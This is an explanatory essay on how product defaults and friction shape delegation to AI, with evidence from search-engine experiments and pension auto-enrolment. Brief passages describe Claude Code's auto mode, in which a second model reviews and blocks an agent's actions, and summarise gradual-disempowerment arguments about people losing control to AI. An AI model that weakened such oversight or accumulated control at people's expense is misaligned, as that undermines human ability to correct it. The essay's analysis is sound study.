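# Defaults, friction and how much people delegate to AI

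## What does it mean for a default to decide how much people delegate to AI?

A default is what happens if a person makes no choice. Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that the person would otherwise have handled. AI products have defaults that affect delegation at many points in a day, often without the user noticing that there was a choice.

Suppose a programmer in Chicago opens an email in Gmail one morning in late 2026 and finds a drafted reply under the message. According to Google's instructions to users, she can tap the draft, edit it if she likes and tap Send. If she does nothing, no reply goes out. But an AI summary appears at the top of a long thread without any action from her, because Google (2026) turns on the summaries, along with a drafting tool, by default.

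Later she searches Google for something. An AI Overview, an answer generated by Google's AI, appears above the links, and if she does nothing, it is the first thing she reads. She can click a filter to see only web links, but she has to do this after each search. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the feature "cannot be turned off".

In the afternoon she starts Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent edits files and runs commands on her computer. She has never changed its settings, so her session begins in what Anthropic calls auto mode. The agent runs commands without routinely asking her, while a second AI model reviews its actions and blocks those it classes as risky. If she does nothing, the work goes ahead. In March it would have stalled, because the default then, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for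 Claude Code*, was to ask for approval at every file write and every shell command.

### Defaults, friction and nudges

An opt-in feature is off until a person turns it on, and an opt-out feature is on until she turns it off. Gmail's thread summaries require a setting called "smart features", which lets Google use the contents of a mailbox to personalise its products. Google starts that setting off in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and on elsewhere. If two programmers want the same thing and neither changes the setting, but one lives in London and the other lives where it starts on, only one of them gets what she wants.

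Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Users who had never set a mode would move to it automatically and see a notice. Those who had set a different mode might see one prompt asking whether to switch.

Active choice is a design with no default, in which the person must choose before continuing. Pure cases are rarer than they look. In early 2025, Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, a help page for administrators, described something close to it. The features were off by default in Europe and Japan, but if an administrator had not set them, a pop-up in Gmail asked each user to decide. If a user can close such a pop-up without answering, the features stay off and the design is opt-in with a reminder.

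People also speak of "no default" when there is one. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines how website owners tell AI companies not to train on their pages. It compares three designs for the platforms that host those sites: opting owners out and telling them so, asking them at sign-up, and setting no default. With no default, most owners never decide and their sites carry no opt-out, which is a default by the definition above. The study also found that settings chosen by vendors made up between 15% and 78% of all the opt-outs it measured. Whether such a setting counts as the owner's own decision is legally unsettled. Similarly, seeing a summary on the Chicago programmer's screen isn't enough to tell whether she wanted one.

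Friction is the time, steps, attention or discomfort involved in an action. She can turn off smart features in the Gmail app or on a computer. On a computer, she has to open Gmail's full settings, scroll to the right heading and untick a box. A related setting for Google's wider office suite requires opening one more menu. These steps may add less friction than the loss of other features. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, points out that Gmail has no single switch for Gemini, Google's AI, and that removing it means losing other features. For instance, unticking the box also removes the cards that track an online order.

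Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, including defaults, friction and smaller details. For example, when Claude Code runs in its older manual mode and pauses for approval of a shell command, one option is to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Users are therefore offered a way to avoid these prompts at the moment they find them most annoying.

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing options or greatly changing the incentives for choosing them. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate screens, gives default settings and visual highlighting of an option as standard digital examples. It classifies defaults as nudges that work without prompting reflection. Some defaults are not nudges, though. AI Overviews are not, because users can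 work around them but have no option to refuse them. A setting that users can refuse only by giving up unrelated features may not be a nudge either.

The last term, considered preference, means what a person would choose when informed, attentive and not pressured by how the choice is presented. It is the hardest of the terms to observe. Researchers have to infer it, for example from what people pick when they are required to choose, or from what they do after living with both arrangements.

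### Four things a default can set

Besides turning AI on or off, a default can set whether it acts or only suggests, whether it asks before acting, and how hard it is for users to take a task back. Users seem to treat such choices as separate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents at home and at work, participants judged separately how much an AI should carry out, how closely they should stay involved, how much it should lead, and who should make consequential decisions.

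The presence of an AI feature is the least of these, but it still matters. *Imposing AI* (2025) catalogues cases such as Strava, an app for recording runs and rides, which introduced AI comments on users' activities with no option to turn them off, and the note-taking program Notion, where a new database comes with an AI summary field that the user has to remove. Whether presence leads directly to delegation depends on the task. Somebody still has to send an email that AI has drafted, but a person who reads an AI answer at the top of a search page and moves on has already delegated the reading and comparing of sources.

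A default that only puts AI suggestions on the screen can still shift part of a decision, while leaving the person with the sense that she made it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people rely on AI advisors, distinguishes choosing an advisor to consult from authorising it to act. But it also cites evidence that AI suggestions influence what people write, and the opinions they express, even when they keep the final say.

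Once an AI agent can act, it matters whether it asks permission first. An approval prompt is the message in which it asks, and the change in Claude Code's default changed who answers. The programmer answers in manual mode, while a second model does most of the answering in auto mode. Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer if the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

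Taking a task back can mean resuming control from now on or undoing what the AI has already done, and products differ on both. Resuming control takes a keystroke in Claude Code and a change of settings in Gmail, while in Google Search the user must do it again with every query. Undoing is easy for a bad draft, which the user can delete, but may be impossible for a deleted database. Defaults therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. Google's search default delegates little to the AI but is nearly impossible to refuse, while Anthropic's delegates a great deal and is easy to reverse, at least for users who think to do so.

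### Who may decide and who in effect decides

The programmer kept the right to decide in all of these cases. She could ignore the draft, scroll past the answer or switch the agent back to manual. To say that a default still "decided" something, we need a distinction that economists drew for human organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions.

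Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must pick one project, or none, from several that look alike at the start. Some of the projects are bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss can spend effort on finding out what each project is worth, and succeeds with probability *E*. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If she is not, and the subordinate is, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth on average only *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because a proposal from someone who knows beats both a blind pick and no project at all. Her expected payoff is

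*E B* + (1 − *E*) *e α B* − the cost of her effort.

The subordinate thus settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although every decision is formally the boss's. If she is busy and *E* is 0.1, while *e* is 0.9, she makes 10% of the decisions, he makes 81%, and in the remaining 9% nothing happens.

The formula also shows why she lets this happen. A little more effort gains her *B*(1 − *eα*) per unit of *E*. That is 0.75*B* with a mediocre subordinate whose interests half agree with hers (*e* and *α* both 0.5), and 0.19*B* with a good one (both 0.9). The better informed the subordinate is and the more his interests match hers, the less she gains by checking him, so a sensible boss checks less. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also reduce checking.

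When the subordinate is an AI agent, the manual mode of Claude Code looks less reassuring. A programmer who approves her fortieth command of the afternoon without reading it has little beyond formal authority, and Anthropic gives habitual approval as one of its reasons for the change. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns more generally that when volume or pressure is high, supervision can become a rubber stamp, with the machine supplying the framing, the alternatives and the recommended choice. Whether people stay in control therefore depends on how much they know when they answer, rather than simply on whether the default asks first.

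The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's boss decides by contract how to divide authority, whereas with a default someone else has already divided it for her. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to companies that buy AI for decision support and describes three levels of control: the vendor trains the system, the organisation configures it, and the user asks the questions. Park focuses on the values that vendors train into models, which their customers cannot undo. Defaults involve the same three levels but are easier to change, since an administrator can often override the vendor and a user can often override both.

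In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) ask who can initiate, veto and override an action in educational software, and under what choice architecture. The same questions are useful for any given product. In auto mode, the programmer starts the task, the agent starts each command, the second model can veto commands, and the programmer can override both if she is watching.

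### Why the question matters for AI risk

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their own societies even if no AI system seizes control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought to run. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI replaces human work and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies and states that insist on human oversight fall behind those that do not, and a loss of human influence in one domain spreads to others, as when firms use their economic power to shape the law.

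Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can go on "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Making each AI do what its user intends is therefore not enough, since the users may be the ones handing over control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this route accumulated delegation. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could change course. The paper counts only a permanent loss of the means to change course as the danger, not dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control.

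The argument is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two such scenarios, including this one, and observes that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the decline of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues also mostly stress competitive pressures on firms and states, and the settings of a mail program look slight next to those. Defaults matter to the argument more narrowly, because they bear on consent.

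People are free to delegate, which is an obvious reply to worries about how much they hand over to AI. Adults give others authority all the time, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower its users, accepts that they sometimes do so voluntarily and distinguishes this deference from disempowerment. A society that weighs the matter and gives its decisions to machines may seem foolish, but it has chosen to do so. The reply depends entirely on people having made that choice. If they merely left a default setting alone, their consent means less. It can still mean something, because someone who would have chosen the same arrangement after careful thought has lost little. How much the consent is worth depends on how often people would have made the same choice themselves.

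### Two readings of the same behaviour

On the preference reading, people delegate as much as they want to, and defaults only save them effort. People who care will change the setting, and the rest are content with it or nearly so. On the default reading, the settings largely determine how much people delegate. People keep the product's default out of inertia or haste, or because they take it as advice, and would have kept a different one just as readily.

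*Imposing AI* leans toward the default reading, but it catalogues designs and does not measure how much use they cause. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) supports the preference reading with an experiment on software that people could operate by hand or through an AI assistant. Average delegation was only modestly higher when people were told to use the assistant first than when they were left to mix the two. The paper concludes that if an instruction cannot produce uniform adoption, a default will not either. That inference is shakier than the finding, because people can see an instruction and decide to ignore it, whereas a default works on people who never notice it. A default could also fall well short of uniform adoption and still account for most delegation.

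The two readings make different predictions. If people's preferences decide how much they delegate, switching a default should change little once people have had time to react. The people with the most at stake should be the first to leave the default, and requiring people to choose should give roughly the same result whatever the old default was. If defaults decide, similar people under opposite settings should keep behaving differently, even where switching takes a single click. Gmail's different defaults in London and Chicago come close to testing this, though the two places also differ in privacy law and much else. The share of users who leave a feature on, which is the figure companies have most readily available, can't distinguish between the readings because both predict that it will be high.

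## Why do people stay with a default?

When most users leave an AI feature on, they may like it, but there are at least four other explanations. Turning it off takes effort. The default can look like advice, or feel like something they already own. And some people never notice that they had a choice. If a company makes the off switch easier to use, the effect will depend on which of these explanations applies.

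### Four reasons for staying

The most obvious reason is effort. Someone who would gain only a little by turning a feature off may sensibly decide not to bother. If effort is the reason, making the feature easier to turn off should lead people to do so if the gain wasn't worth the effort before but now is. The programmer in Chicago, who has to scroll through Gmail's full settings to untick a box, might untick it if it were next to the summary.

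People may also treat a default as a recommendation. A Gmail user might assume that Google turned on AI summaries because most people find them useful. Making the summaries easier to turn off will do little to change her behaviour, because she isn't trying to turn them off. Her opinion of Google matters more. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) cites a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

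Endowment means that people feel the default is already theirs. They judge the alternative by what they would give up, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains. Losing the summaries can therefore feel worse than never having had them. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention a study in which labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive, even though the label was arbitrary. Making the switch easier should not help much here either, because a person who switches with one click still loses the summaries.

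Finally, some people stay with a default through inattention, because they don't know they can change it. A more visible switch might help them a lot, but one that is only easier to use would not. The same change often makes a switch both easier and more visible. If Google moved the control from a settings page to the inbox, it would be quicker to use and harder to miss. If more people then turned the feature off, Google couldn't tell from the increase whether effort or inattention had stopped them before.

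### A model of who leaves

A simple formula combines these explanations:

share who leave = *a* × P(*G* > *c*).

Here *a* is the chance that a person notices the choice, *G* is what she expects to gain by switching, and *c* is the opt-out cost, which combines all the burdens of leaving into one amount. (Economists who study pensions have tried to estimate *c* in dollars.) Effort raises *c* and inattention lowers *a*. Endorsement lowers *G*, because a person who takes the default as good advice expects less from the alternative. Endowment also lowers *G*, although one could count the feeling of loss as part of *c* instead.

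Suppose an AI feature is on by default and 60% of users would prefer it off, but only 50% would gain enough to justify *c*, the effort of turning it off. If 40% of users, whatever their preference, notice that they can turn it off, then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, do so. If the company makes the switch effortless, so that *c* is zero, this rises to 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. If it instead leaves the switch as it was but makes sure everyone notices it, the share rises from 20% to 50%.

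After the first of these changes, 36% of the company's users would still have a feature they would rather not have. The company could easily conclude that nearly everyone else was content, because only four more users in a hundred left when it removed all the friction.

With other numbers, effort matters more. If 90% of users notice the choice but only 10% would gain more than *c*, then 9% leave. Making the switch effortless raises the share who leave to 54%, while getting everyone to notice the choice raises it only to 10%. We need measurements to find out which case is typical.

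It also simplifies by treating noticing as unrelated to the gain, although people who hate a feature are probably more likely to look for a way to turn it off. And *G* is the gain a person *expects*, and that expectation may be wrong if she has never tried the alternative.

### An experiment on search engines

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that separates these factors unusually well. New browsers come with a default search engine, such as Google on Chrome or Microsoft's Bing on Edge, which users can change in the settings. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited American desktop users from an online survey panel, had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches, and followed them for two months. Of the 1,461 people in the final sample, 96% used Google at the start.

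The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. A control group saw instructions about bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search engines, and Bing's share of their searches stayed at about 1%.

People in the active choice group had to choose a default search engine and then received step-by-step guidance on setting it. This removed inattention and nearly all of the effort, but Bing's share rose only from 0.7% to 1.9%. (The January 2025 version of the paper put the effect at 1.1 percentage points.) So very few Google users had been staying only because they hadn't got round to switching.

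A third group, the largest, received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, and then also had to make an active choice. During the two weeks, Bing's share was 31% among those offered $1 and 74% among those offered $25. Many people barely cared which search engine they used, while others cared a great deal. Of those who switched for $10, 33% chose to keep Bing after the payments stopped. In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said that it was better than they had expected and 57% that they had got used to it.

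The last group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After that, anyone who wanted Google back had to remember to change the setting. Among those who had complied, Bing's share was still 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why they were still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it.

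### Separating cost, beliefs and inattention

The active choice group differed from the control group only in getting a prompt and some help. The two groups' results were so close that the effort of switching can't have kept many users on Google.

Comparing the active choice group with the group offered two weeks of payments to try Bing shows the effect of beliefs. Both groups eventually made a free choice with the same guidance. By the end of the experiment, Bing's share was 2.5% in the active choice group and 22% in the paid group, including those who had turned down the money. Google users had underestimated Bing, and a choice screen did not correct this belief.

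The difference between the two groups that received money shows the effect of inattention. Many people in both groups had tried Bing, but only those paid for two weeks had to choose a search engine again afterwards. Bing's share settled at about 40% in the group that didn't have to choose again, compared with 22% in the group that did.

Allcott and colleagues fitted these results with a model that closely resembles the formula above. They estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the setting, and that each of the rest has an 82% chance of considering it in any two-week period. In the long run *a* is therefore about 0.66. The estimated cost of switching is effectively zero, at less than half a cent per two-week period.

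Allcott and colleagues reject the explanation that inattentive users were sensibly saving time on a choice that mattered little to them. If that were so, people with a strong preference for Google should have gone back to it quickly after the two days on Bing, because they had the most to gain. Too few of them did. This result fits poorly with the preference reading, which predicts that people with the most at stake will be the first to leave a default.

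The results for people who started on Bing are less certain because there were only 65 of them. Asking them to choose a search engine raised Google's share from 3.8% to 18%, so the default seems to have kept more people on Bing than on Google. Trying Google for two weeks made no further difference, presumably because they already knew what it was like.

### What different defaults would do

The researchers then used their model to simulate other arrangements for the American desktop market. Consumer surplus here means how much more or less an arrangement is worth to users, in dollars, than the present one.

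| Arrangement | Google's share | Change in consumer surplus, per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Active choice and correct beliefs together | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as default on all browsers | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
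| Bing as default for two weeks, then a choice screen on Chrome | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

If everyone had to choose a search engine, users would get 92% of the benefit of removing every friction, but Google's share would barely change. A few Chrome users would switch to Bing and slightly more Edge users would switch to Google, so the changes would nearly cancel out. Market share is therefore a poor guide to whether people have the search engine they want.

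Making Bing the default everywhere would change the market far more, but it would also cause a large loss, because inattentive people who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing. The size of the loss is uncertain because it depends on how strongly the keenest users prefer Google. The model caps that preference at $25 per two weeks. With a cap of $50, the loss rises to about $110 a year.

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine. Allcott and colleagues argue that being the default is valuable mainly because it keeps people from ever trying Bing, rather than because it stops people who want Bing from using it.

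I think this finding carries over to AI better than the particular numbers do, and it complicates both readings.

When an AI feature is on by default, people try it, and some come to like it. If they were then asked to choose, they would keep it out of a real preference, though the default led them to form it.

There are limits to how far these results generalise. The participants were survey-takers on desktop computers and had more education and higher incomes than the average American. Choosing a search engine is also a low-stakes decision compared with letting an agent run commands.

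### How large are default effects?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. But the results varied widely. Uptake was clearly higher under opt-out in 46 comparisons, not clearly different in 10, and significantly lower in 2. Chance accounts for only about 2% of this variation.

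To explain the rest, two coders rated how strongly endorsement, endowment and ease were likely to affect choices in each experiment. Effects were larger where the design suggested endorsement or endowment, while ease made no detectable difference. But the experiments rarely varied effort, so this result doesn't show that effort is unimportant. Governments and companies do vary how much effort it takes to opt out. Chile, for example, once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

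Effort seems to matter a lot in studies that vary it. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled interventions that add or remove friction. Those that worked through effort had the largest average effect, at 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for those that worked through attention. This need not conflict with the search-engine experiment, since changing a browser setting takes far less effort than obtaining a notarised statement.

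Published averages may be too high, however, because striking results are easier to publish. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.45, later revised to 0.43. The average for defaults was 0.62. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that adjusts for missing unfavourable results, and the overall average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change how options are structured, which include defaults, their estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They considered the evidence on this group inconclusive.

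In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found average effects close to zero, but they named defaults as an exception to their scepticism.

The corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91% of the estimates in the data are positive, and that the average falls to zero only if true effects are assumed to be spread symmetrically around it. That would mean a great many nudges backfired and were never published. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) doubt that the average means anything, because one of the interventions counted as a nudge was a cafeteria serving larger portions of pasta. They add that researchers may have stopped running experiments on defaults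 because everyone already expects defaults to work, which would bias the average downwards.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided some of these problems by obtaining every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those in the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. After *Meaningless Means #2* (Simonsohn and colleagues, 2022) found invalid studies among the academic ones, DellaVigna and Linos lowered the academic average to 6.4 points, which is still several times the nudge units' figure.

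These figures cover many kinds of nudge, so they don't show how much to discount the 27 points for defaults. Defaults seem very likely to have some effect on average, but 27 points may well be too high. The effects vary so much that a company would learn more from testing a setting on its own users than from any of these averages.

### When defaults weaken or reverse

Defaults have less influence on people who have time to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults that favoured a desired action worked better when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer, these defaults had little or no advantage. People often come across an AI feature while busy with something else, so its default may influence them more than it would if they stopped to consider it.

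Familiarity with the choice may also matter. Simonsohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which economists could pay a fee to offset the carbon emissions of their travel to a conference. With an opt-in design 39% paid, compared with 44% with an opt-out design. Economists have probably thought about such fees more than most people have, so they may have had less need to treat the default as a hint about what to choose.

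The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* similarly concludes that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. This is hard to reconcile with the results on decision time, unless people in a hurry follow the default because they haven't had time to work out what they want.

Experience can also make people more likely to stay with a default if they have used nothing else, as with the Google users who had never tried Bing.

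Defaults sometimes backfire, as they did in two of the 58 comparisons that Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled. Distrust is one possible reason. A user who suspects that a company turned on an AI feature for its own benefit may take the default as a reason to turn it off.

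## How much did automatic enrolment change pension saving, and for how long?

Pensions give the best evidence on how long default effects last, because economists have followed employees for years after their employers changed a pension default. Most of this research concerns the American 401(k), a workplace retirement account into which employees put a share of their salary, usually before income tax. Many employers add a matching contribution. Anyone who withdraws money before age 59½ usually pays a 10% penalty as well as income tax.

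Some 401(k) plans are opt-in. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs an employee up at a default contribution rate, and she can change the rate or leave.

### The first result

In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company moved its new employees from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Until then, anyone who wanted to join the pension plan had to fill in a form or make a phone call, choose a contribution rate of up to 15% of pay, and divide the money among several funds. Now, unless a new employee chose otherwise, the company put 3% of her pay into a money market fund, which is safe but earns little. The matching contributions and the choice of funds stayed the same.

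Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before a company introduced automatic enrolment with people hired in the year after, when both groups had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% under opt-in and 86% under automatic enrolment. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period for joining the plan, but this seems to have made little difference. Among employees who had to sign up themselves, about 49% had joined by their second year, whether or not they had waited the full year.

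An experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees' defaults also found a large effect. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, report that enrolling employees in a savings account by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% matching contribution.

At the American company, the default also influenced how much people saved and where they put it. Among new employees, 61% had both the default 3% rate and the default money market fund, which only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen together. Earlier employees had most often saved 6%, the highest rate the employer would match. Madrian and Shea's figures suggest that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and saved more without automatic enrolment.

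Participation more than doubled, but the average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying these averages by the participation rates shows that the average contribution across all employees rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%.

Even in these early data, the share of automatically enrolled participants who had kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. But participation barely changed after the first month, when about 15% of new employees opted out of the plan.

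Madrian and Shea concluded that many employees under the old system had wanted to save but kept putting it off. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that provides some support for this. It had required new employees to make an active choice about joining, and then switched to opt-in. Three months into the job, participation was 28 percentage points higher under active choice, and opt-in took two and a half years to reach the same level. If many people would have joined eventually, automatic enrolment mostly made them join sooner, and its effect on saving should shrink with time.

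### What shrank the estimate

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation, or both. Automatic escalation raises employees' contribution rates every year unless they opt out. At these firms, the annual increase was 1% of pay. The researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before, using up to five years of records for each.

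To count only money that stayed in the retirement system, the researchers took each employee's balance after she had changed jobs and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced it, assuming a 5% annual return. The average difference between the two groups is a steady-state effect, meaning how much more people would save if every employer they worked for had the same kind of plan and they behaved the same way in each job.

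For the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, Beshears and colleagues show how the estimate shrinks as the calculation takes in more of what happened:

| What the calculation includes | Rise in saving, as % of income |
|---|---|
| First-year behaviour, assumed to continue | 2.2 |
| Behaviour over five years | 1.8 |
| The same, minus employer contributions lost on leaving | 1.5 |
| The same, minus savings withdrawn as well | 0.6 |

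The estimate first falls from 2.2% to 1.8% because employees hired under opt-in raised their contributions faster than those hired under automatic enrolment.

The effect on saving falls again because people change jobs. An employer's contributions often "vest" only after some time, and employees who leave before then forfeit them. At four of the nine firms, employees who left within three years lost all of these contributions. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of employees had left within five years.

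Withdrawals account for the largest fall, from 1.5% to 0.6%. People who left a job cashed out an average of 42% of their balance. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the employee a cheque without her consent, and nearly all of this money left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment created many small accounts, so the people it enrolled lost a larger share of their savings this way.

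An employee with $800 in her account might therefore have ended up with no pension savings without doing anything, because one default enrolled her and another cashed her out. The final figure of 0.6% understates how far people followed defaults, although many people with larger balances chose to withdraw their money.

Automatic escalation had less effect than expected because many employees refused it. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly by counting people who had not opted out before their first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions went up. At the five firms with escalation, only 40% of employees still in the job had the increase on the date it was first due. In a larger sample of 21 plans, acceptance was 43% on the date of the first increase, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Employees who changed jobs also went back to the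 lowest rate.

The revised estimate is that adding escalation raised saving by 0.2% of income, down from 0.3% in the August 2024 version. This estimate is less certain than the one for enrolment. Only two firms added escalation separately, and acceptance in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, was about 63%. With acceptance that high, the estimate would be 0.9% of income.

Nine firms is a small sample, and the results varied a lot between them. An increase of 0.6% of income means people saved about a fifth more than they would have under opt-in. Beshears and colleagues add that withdrawals are not necessarily bad for people, because someone between jobs may urgently need the money.

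### Catching up, and the cost of opting out

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and found the usual large effects of automatic enrolment after 12 months. By 36 months, the average increase in savings was modest, but savings were considerably more equal.

Choukhmane (2019), an early draft of the same paper, compares employees at 34 firms with a 3% default. After three years, the median employee hired under opt-in had paid in as much as the median employee hired under automatic enrolment. A gap remained at the 25th percentile, so the lasting effect was on people who would otherwise have saved little or nothing.

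These comparisons followed people who stayed in their jobs. Choi and colleagues also counted the many who left before they could catch up, which helps explain why their estimate was still 1.8% after including five years of behaviour.

Catching up also changes the estimate of the opt-out cost. Suppose two employees each earn $40,000, and their employer adds 50 cents for every dollar they save, up to 6% of pay. One saves 3% in both years, while the other saves nothing in the first year and 6% in the second. Judged on the first year alone, the second employee has missed $600 in matching contributions, so she must find signing up very burdensome. After two years, both have received $1,200 in matching contributions, and she has lost very little by waiting.

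Earlier studies covered shorter periods and estimated opt-out costs of $1,000 to $2,000 or more. In Choukhmane's model, people can make up for missed contributions, and the published paper estimates the cost at about $250 for each change of contribution rate.

Choukhmane's $250 includes the mental effort of noticing a choice and working out what to do, so a company that made its opt-out form easier might remove only a small part of it. Not all of the $250 necessarily counts as a loss to the employee. It also isn't directly comparable with the search-engine experiment's estimated switching cost of less than a cent, because that model treated inattention separately.

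An opt-out cost also implies that people will leave a default if it is far enough from what they want. An employee who wants to save 1% might accept a 3% default but change a 6% default to 1%. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* reports this pattern. When employers raised the default by three percentage points, average contributions rose by about 1.5% of pay. But participation fell by 1.7 points, and the share of employees who saved something, but less than the old default, rose by 3.4 points.

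Laibson and Beshears (2025) studied a plan with an unusually high default contribution rate of 12%, which suited few employees. After a year, 25% were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed were disproportionately the employees least able to afford it, with incomes about a third lower than you would expect from their contribution rate.

### Evidence from Britain

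From 2012, Britain required employers to enrol their workers in a pension automatically, starting with the largest firms. For a few years, until the rule also covered smaller firms, some people moved from an employer that had enrolled them to one where they had to sign up themselves. If automatic enrolment had given them a habit of saving, they should have joined the new pension more often than other recruits.

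In Choukhmane's final figures, among people who moved to an employer without automatic enrolment, pension participation was 12.8 percentage points lower if their previous employer had been covered by the policy. There was no such drop if the new employer also enrolled people automatically. Some of those who didn't join may have been waiting for their new employer to enrol them. Among people whose new employer was not due to do so within a year, the estimated drop was 7.5 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

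Higher pension contributions also don't mean that people save more overall. Beshears and colleagues describe a study of small British employers that were randomly assigned dates to start automatic enrolment. It raised pension contributions by £32 to £38 a month, but unsecured debt rose by £7, which offset about a fifth of the increase. Choukhmane and Palmer (2025) found that when minimum contributions later rose from 2% to 8% of salary, people paid for only a third of the increase by spending less. They covered the rest by borrowing more and putting less into other savings.

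British workers did not opt out noticeably more often as the minimum contribution rose, but most employees in the American sample avoided their first automatic increase. The British default was also the lowest contribution allowed, so workers who disliked the increase had to leave the pension and lose their employer's contribution, which rose from 1% to 3% of pay. American employees could keep saving at their old rate. British workers may therefore have stayed because opting out became more expensive, rather than because they were happier with the default.

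### What carries over to AI

The pension results show that a default can have a large effect at first and a small one later. The same could happen with an AI feature.

Suppose a company gives two offices of 100 people each an AI tool that drafts replies to customers. The tool is on by default in one office and off in the other. In each office, 60 people would want it on if they thought about it. Every month, a fifth of those who haven't yet thought about the setting think about it and choose what they want.

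The difference between the offices is 100 users on the first day, 51 after three months and 7 after a year. A manager will conclude either that the default determines everything or that people simply use the tool if they like it, depending on whether they check in the first week or after a year. If 34 people in each office never think about the setting, which is the share that the search-engine researchers estimated, the difference is still 39 after a year and never falls below 34.

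The effect of an AI default could fade faster than that of a pension default because people encounter it more often. An employee is enrolled in a pension when she starts a job, and after that she sees only a line on her payslip. Someone who dislikes AI drafts is reminded of them every time she opens her email, though the reminders only help if she knows she can turn the drafts off. A default that lets an agent act without asking is also harder to notice, because she sees no prompts.

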